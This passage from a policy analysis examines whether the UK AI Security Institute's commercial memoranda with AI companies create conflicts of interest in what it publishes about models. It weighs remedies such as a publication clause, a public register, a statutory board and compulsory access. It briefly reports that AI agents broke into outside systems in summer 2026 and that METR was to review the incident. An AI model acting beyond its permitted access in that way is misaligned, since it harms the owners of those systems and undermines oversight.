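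The public counts of reports are too small to prove much about whether the memoranda affected publication. The institute published one report on a named Anthropic model in the 12 months before that company's memorandum, counting from February 2024, when it first announced tests on unreleased models. It published four in the following 20 months. The increase could easily be luck. If reports appeared at random and at a steady rate, each of the five would have a 20 in 32 chance of falling in the later period, and four or more would do so about 38% of the time. Including Google DeepMind and Cohere would add nothing to the comparison, because neither had a report in either period.

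Even with more cases, comparing findings from before and after the memoranda would involve some difficulty, because the models changed so much. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. Findings would therefore have become more alarming after the memoranda even if the institute's standards had stayed the same. The institute also gained staff and better tests, which probably increased the number of reports.

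The signing dates are also a poor guide to when commercial ties began. OpenAI was supplying the government before it signed, and Google's £5 billion pledge came months before its memorandum. A better study would use the dates when departments chose a supplier, launched a service or announced an investment. The period around the launch of the GOV.UK assistant would be particularly useful, because that is when ministers would have most reason to worry about a negative report on Claude.

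With so few cases, an investigator would learn more from reading drafts than from counting reports. Someone with access to the first and final versions of the Mythos and Astra reports could see what changed, who asked for the changes and why. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the July incident, although the two had not yet settled the scope. A review of the agents' behaviour could answer the question about commercial pressure only if METR were also able to examine how the institute decided what to publish.

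## How could assessment be separated from commercial dealings, and at what cost?

In July 2026, on his first day as prime minister, Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. This partly separated assessment from commercial dealings, apparently unintentionally. Ministers said the change was meant to promote growth and strengthen the centre of government, and did not mention conflicts of interest.

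### What the end of DSIT changed

The institute is in the Cabinet Office, digital services are in the culture department, and science and innovation are in the business department, so a company now has to deal with at least three departments. That makes it harder to combine a model test, a chatbot and a data centre in a single deal.

The separation is incomplete, however, because the institute's new department, the Cabinet Office, also promotes AI. The department said it was taking on the institute, along with AI strategy and public-sector adoption, to speed up the civil service's use of AI.

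It is unclear which department is now responsible for the memoranda. The UK government signed Anthropic's in DSIT's name, and the Cabinet Office did not mention the memoranda when it announced where DSIT's work would go. The memoranda have no legal force, so ministers did not have to transfer them as they would a contract. In practice, they last as long as both sides act on them, and no minister appears to have withdrawn one. Lloyd (2026, *DeepMind*) told the House of Lords in February that work on Google DeepMind's memorandum had begun but was "still in its early phases" for many commitments. The Cabinet Office is most likely responsible because it took over AI strategy, but it would need the other departments to deliver much of what the memoranda describe.

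Narayan, the minister for AI, also still combines the roles, serving in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, he said in October that he and two other ministers would lead the urgent use of frontier models to find weaknesses in government computer systems. Officials had already found and fixed more than 400 software flaws this way. This is a sensible use of the technology, but the minister who speaks for the testers also helps lead a project that depends on the kind of model they test.

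The reorganisation gives some idea of the problems a further separation might cause. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop warned that restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. She also argued that DSIT had an advantage because it could consider AI together with digital government and other technologies. According to Raconteur, Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. Losing staff may be the most serious risk for the institute, whose hundred or so technical staff could earn more at the companies they test.

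Parliamentary scrutiny also became more awkward. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which produced the Commons report on AI safety in November, is responsible for examining the business department, but the institute is in the Cabinet Office. So far, this has not stopped the committee from questioning the institute.

### How other agreements divide the work

DSIT left the institute out of at least one AI partnership, its June 2025 memorandum with NVIDIA on skills. The institute probably lost little by this, since NVIDIA mainly sells chips.

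Other governments have also combined these subjects. The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, just over a year after Britain's. Its title also includes "AI opportunities", and its stated goals are to capture those opportunities, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Australia has its own AI safety institute, which ITPro described as a copy of the voluntary British model, so its government faces the same question about its testers, though on a smaller scale if it buys less and attracts less investment.

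Canada's position with Cohere is potentially more difficult. Its government is both an investor in the company and a partner, and it also has a safety institute. An investor has a more direct interest in a company's reputation than a customer does, because a customer can switch suppliers after a bad test result. Britain could face a similar difficulty if its Sovereign AI Fund backed a company whose models became advanced enough for the British institute to test.

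The clearest alternative is the set of testing agreements that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its predecessor signed with AI companies. It is unclear whether the first two, from 2024, still operate in their original form.

These agreements show that the same companies will sign a document about testing alone, but they are weaker evidence that doing so protects the testers. The American centre is part of the Department of Commerce, which exists mainly to help American business and so has an interest in the companies' success whatever the agreements cover. The White House's reported request to keep models from British testers also shows how easily politics can affect a technical arrangement.

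### Changes that need no new law

The possible remedies address different failures. Officials might accept weak testing terms in return for investment, or soften a finding to protect a project. A company might withhold a model. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether any of this had happened.

| Remedy | Trading away testing terms | Softening a finding | Withholding a model | Checks by outsiders |
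|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate documents | Helps | No effect | No effect | Helps if both are public |
| Clause protecting publication | Helps a little | Helps | No effect | Helps |
| Rule against commercial interference | Helps a little | Helps below ministerial level | No effect | Little effect |
| Public register of dealings | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps most |
| Statutory institute with its own board | Helps | Helps most | No effect | Helps if the law requires publication |
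| Compulsory access | Helps | Helps by reducing fear of lost access | Helps most | Little effect |

Using separate documents, like the institute's own research memorandum with Google DeepMind, would be the easiest change. It would require some extra legal work and make the announcement slightly less impressive, but the benefit would also be small while one minister oversaw both documents. There seems to be no organised campaign for it, perhaps because critics of the memoranda have been more concerned about data and dependence on large companies.

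A clause protecting publication would do more. It could let the institute decide what to publish, allow the company to correct factual errors, and give the company a fixed period to repair a fault, without giving the company or a commercial department a veto. Security researchers already use such deadlines, often 90 days, when they report flaws to software makers. The institute would still leave out instructions that could help an attacker but could state that it had done so.

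The clause would not be enforceable in a non-binding memorandum, but a tester could still cite it when a manager suggested waiting until after a product launch. Its main drawback is that a company might share less. The company's lawyers could reasonably hesitate to give unreleased models or private details of its safeguards to a body that had promised to publish, so the clause would have to protect trade secrets while letting the body publish the test result. None of the parliamentary committees that reported in 2026 appears to have asked for such a clause.

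A strict rule keeping commercial teams away from findings would be dangerous, because the team running a public service needs an immediate warning of a dangerous flaw. Officials about to sign a contract should also know about serious faults in the product. It would make more sense to let both groups see relevant findings but forbid them to change or delay a report. If national security required a delay, a named official outside the commercial team could approve it in writing, for a limited time.

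In 2024, before the memoranda existed, a House of Lords committee recommended "enhanced governance measures" in DSIT and the regulators, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. The committee was worried about groupthink and "inadvertent regulatory capture", in which officials come to see a subject as the industry does. The same measures could cover purchases, which the committee was not discussing, and would require little beyond officials' time. But a minister responsible for both assessment and commercial dealings could still ask for a delay, and a civil servant might find it hard to refuse.

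A public register would help outsiders most. For each developer, it could list contracts (including those through resellers), free software, staff on loan, investment announcements and meetings with ministers. After a model's release, the register could also record whether the institute had tested the model and when testing finished. This would give researchers much of the data they now lack to compare how quickly the institute reports on different companies.

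MPs have asked for parts of this. Computing reported in July 2025 that MPs, campaigners and academics wanted more transparency about the OpenAI deal. A year earlier, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused to let the institute test their models before release. Naming them would put some pressure on companies but could also embarrass ministers trying to repair a relationship. Ministers have cited commercial and security reasons for refusing to give details of testing, and publishing a register after a delay of several months would meet much of that objection.

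### An institute with its own board

Members of Parliament have asked several times whether the institute should have legal powers, which would let it require things from companies. Legal independence is a separate matter and would limit what ministers could require from the institute. A law could provide either without the other, but only independence would directly address the government's own conflict of interest.

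Britain dealt with a similar conflict in 2010, when it gave the job of producing official economic forecasts to the Office for Budget Responsibility because chancellors had an interest in optimistic ones. The Treasury still funds the office, but ministers do not write its conclusions. An AI institute on the same lines could have a legal duty to publish its findings, with exceptions for dangerous details, and a board that approved its testing priorities.

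Such an institute would still depend on ministers to set its budget and perhaps to appoint its board. Many people qualified for the board would have worked for AI companies or invested in them, so rules on personal conflicts of interest would matter more. Parliament could reduce ministers' influence by approving the chair and setting the budget several years ahead, but this would make it harder to remove a poor chair or respond to a sudden need for more staff.

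Separation could also reduce the institute's influence. Its researchers work with Britain's national security agencies, and its directors can take a warning straight to the prime minister, as they did in November. A body at arm's length from ministers might wait longer for a meeting and see less secret information. The Office for Budget Responsibility avoids part of this problem because the law gives it a right to government information. A statutory institute would need a similar right and a way to obtain information from companies.

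Setting up the body would also take time and money. Raconteur cited an estimate that creating a government department costs at least £15 million at the start and far more in lost productivity. The institute is much smaller than a department, so the initial cost should be lower, but its staff would go through a second reorganisation in a short time.

The institute does not sell AI products, so it has less of a conflict of interest than a company testing its own models, but the government that employs its testers has interests too. Some observers would still consider separation unnecessary. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, praised the institute because it "lacks commercial conflicts of interest", without mentioning the government's interests. The article also reported that strict non-disclosure agreements bind the staff, so a tester who came under pressure would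 have trouble telling anyone outside.

Private testing firms could do some of the work instead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks whether testing organisations are competent, certify firms that meet standards the institute would help set. More testers would make it harder for one department to control what the public learns. But developers would pay many of these firms, which would give the firms their own reason to be lenient.

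Ministers also hope to build testing into an industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite government figures showing that the British industry provides 12,500 jobs, is worth more than £1 billion a year, and could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If the institute set the standards for firms that ministers wanted to promote, the government would have a commercial interest in testing as well as in the models.

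### Compulsory access and the value of goodwill

A legal right to test models would make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons business committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access" and to provide evidence for their safety claims.

The committee proposes a separate regulator rather than turning the institute into one. The regulator could require independent checks, pause dangerous training, delay or ban a product's release and suspend a service. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This would help the testers because companies would direct most of their lobbying at the regulator, which could keep a product off the market. It would not by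 itself make the institute independent of ministers.

The earlier example with invented numbers helps show why compulsory access and independence work better together. Suppose again that access to the company's models and the government's commercial project are each worth 20. Full publication has a benefit of 3 and a 10% risk of retaliation, while a vaguer report has a benefit of 2 and a 1% risk. Assume that an independent decision-maker ignores the commercial project, and that a perfect access law removes the risk of losing access to the models.

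| Arrangement | Value at stake for the decision-maker | Full report, after expected loss | Vaguer report, after expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reform | 40 | -1 | 1.6 | Vaguer |
| Independence only | 20 | 1 | 1.8 | Vaguer |
| Compulsory access only | 20 | 1 | 1.8 | Vaguer |
| Both reforms | 0 | 3 | 2 | Full |

Each reform alone halves the value at stake, but with these numbers the decision-maker still prefers a vaguer report. Full publication becomes the better choice once the value at stake falls below about 11. If an independent person made the decision, the access law would therefore need to remove only about half the danger of losing access. One reform could be enough with different numbers, and a conscientious official might publish in full anyway.

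A law requiring developers to give testers access to their models would have many gaps. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could respond by launching there later or not at all. British law also could not override an American ban on sharing a model with foreign testers.

A company could also follow the law while giving testers very little help. It might hand over the public version a day before launch, with every filter switched on and nobody available to answer questions. A useful law would need to cover the time allowed for testing and access to versions of the model that don't refuse requests. Even then, officials could not easily write a rule that made a company's engineers volunteer the internal details that proved so useful in 2025, so testing would still depend partly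 on goodwill.

European experience so far is a reason to keep expectations modest. According to ITPro, parts of the EU's AI Act that require testing had come into effect by August 2026, yet the EU's cybersecurity agency was still waiting for Mythos 5.1 in September. The comparison is imperfect because that agency does not enforce the Act.

An independent institute might lose the leverage that purchases give the government, though the dispute over Mythos 5.1 suggests that this leverage was limited. Purchases may still have helped less visibly, for instance by making it easier for a minister to call a chief executive when the institute needed something.

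The government could still keep its leverage after separating the roles. The Government Digital Service could refuse to buy a model for an important service until the institute had tested it, but its staff would have no control over the test or the report. This would give companies a reason to grant the testers access, while the testers would have no stake in a sale. The main drawback is that public services might have to wait longer for new models or reject a good product because the company refused the test. Smaller companies could also struggle to meet the requirement, so it would make sense to limit it to frontier models in sensitive services.

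### What the government planned by December 2026

Ministers did not commit to legal powers for the institute while they were signing the memoranda. In a UK parliamentary answer on 18 July 2025, three days before the OpenAI memorandum was published, the junior minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd gave a similar parliamentary answer that October when asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute.

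AI agents broke into outside systems in summer 2026. By October, Narayan had moved from considering compulsory testing to promising to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in the same article that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

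Parliamentary committees have been more specific. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. In November the business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so a full response was not due until January 2027.

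On 30 November Burnham set out four aims for an international agreement. According to 10 Downing Street, one is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". He plans to pursue this through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and the institute was to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting.

Burnham proposes checks that are independent of the developers, which would be a considerable improvement on companies judging their own models. The testers could meet that standard and still work for a government that buys the models and wants the companies' investment. An international agreement could help if several countries took part in the tests, since a government with no British projects to protect would have less reason to accept a softened report. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries but has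 not proposed giving them a say in what it publishes.

The Budget also added £500 million for work that includes testing frontier models, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much would go to the institute. Extra funding could pay for more thorough tests, but it would not make the institute more independent if ministers could change the amount every year.

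The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the main government bill under discussion, would tighten security rules for essential services, extend those rules to data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan also wanted amendments on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Polo warned that the reporting duty might apply only to the essential services that suffer an attack, and not to the AI companies.

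Ministers had also promised an amendment requiring a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services. If the rules did cover them, a department might have to report a serious attack on its own AI assistant, which would make it harder to keep a failure quiet. But a flaw that testers found before anyone exploited it might not count as an attack, so the department might still be able to choose when to disclose it.

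Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went much further with a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill defines this as AI able to cause serious damage to British security by making the authorities ineffective. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes much further progress as unlikely without government support. The article also reports that the government had rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch".

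None of the government's announced plans would give the institute its own board, a legal right to publish or the power to demand models. Ministers could introduce separate documents, a publication rule and a register without waiting for Parliament, but by early December they had not publicly committed to any of these.
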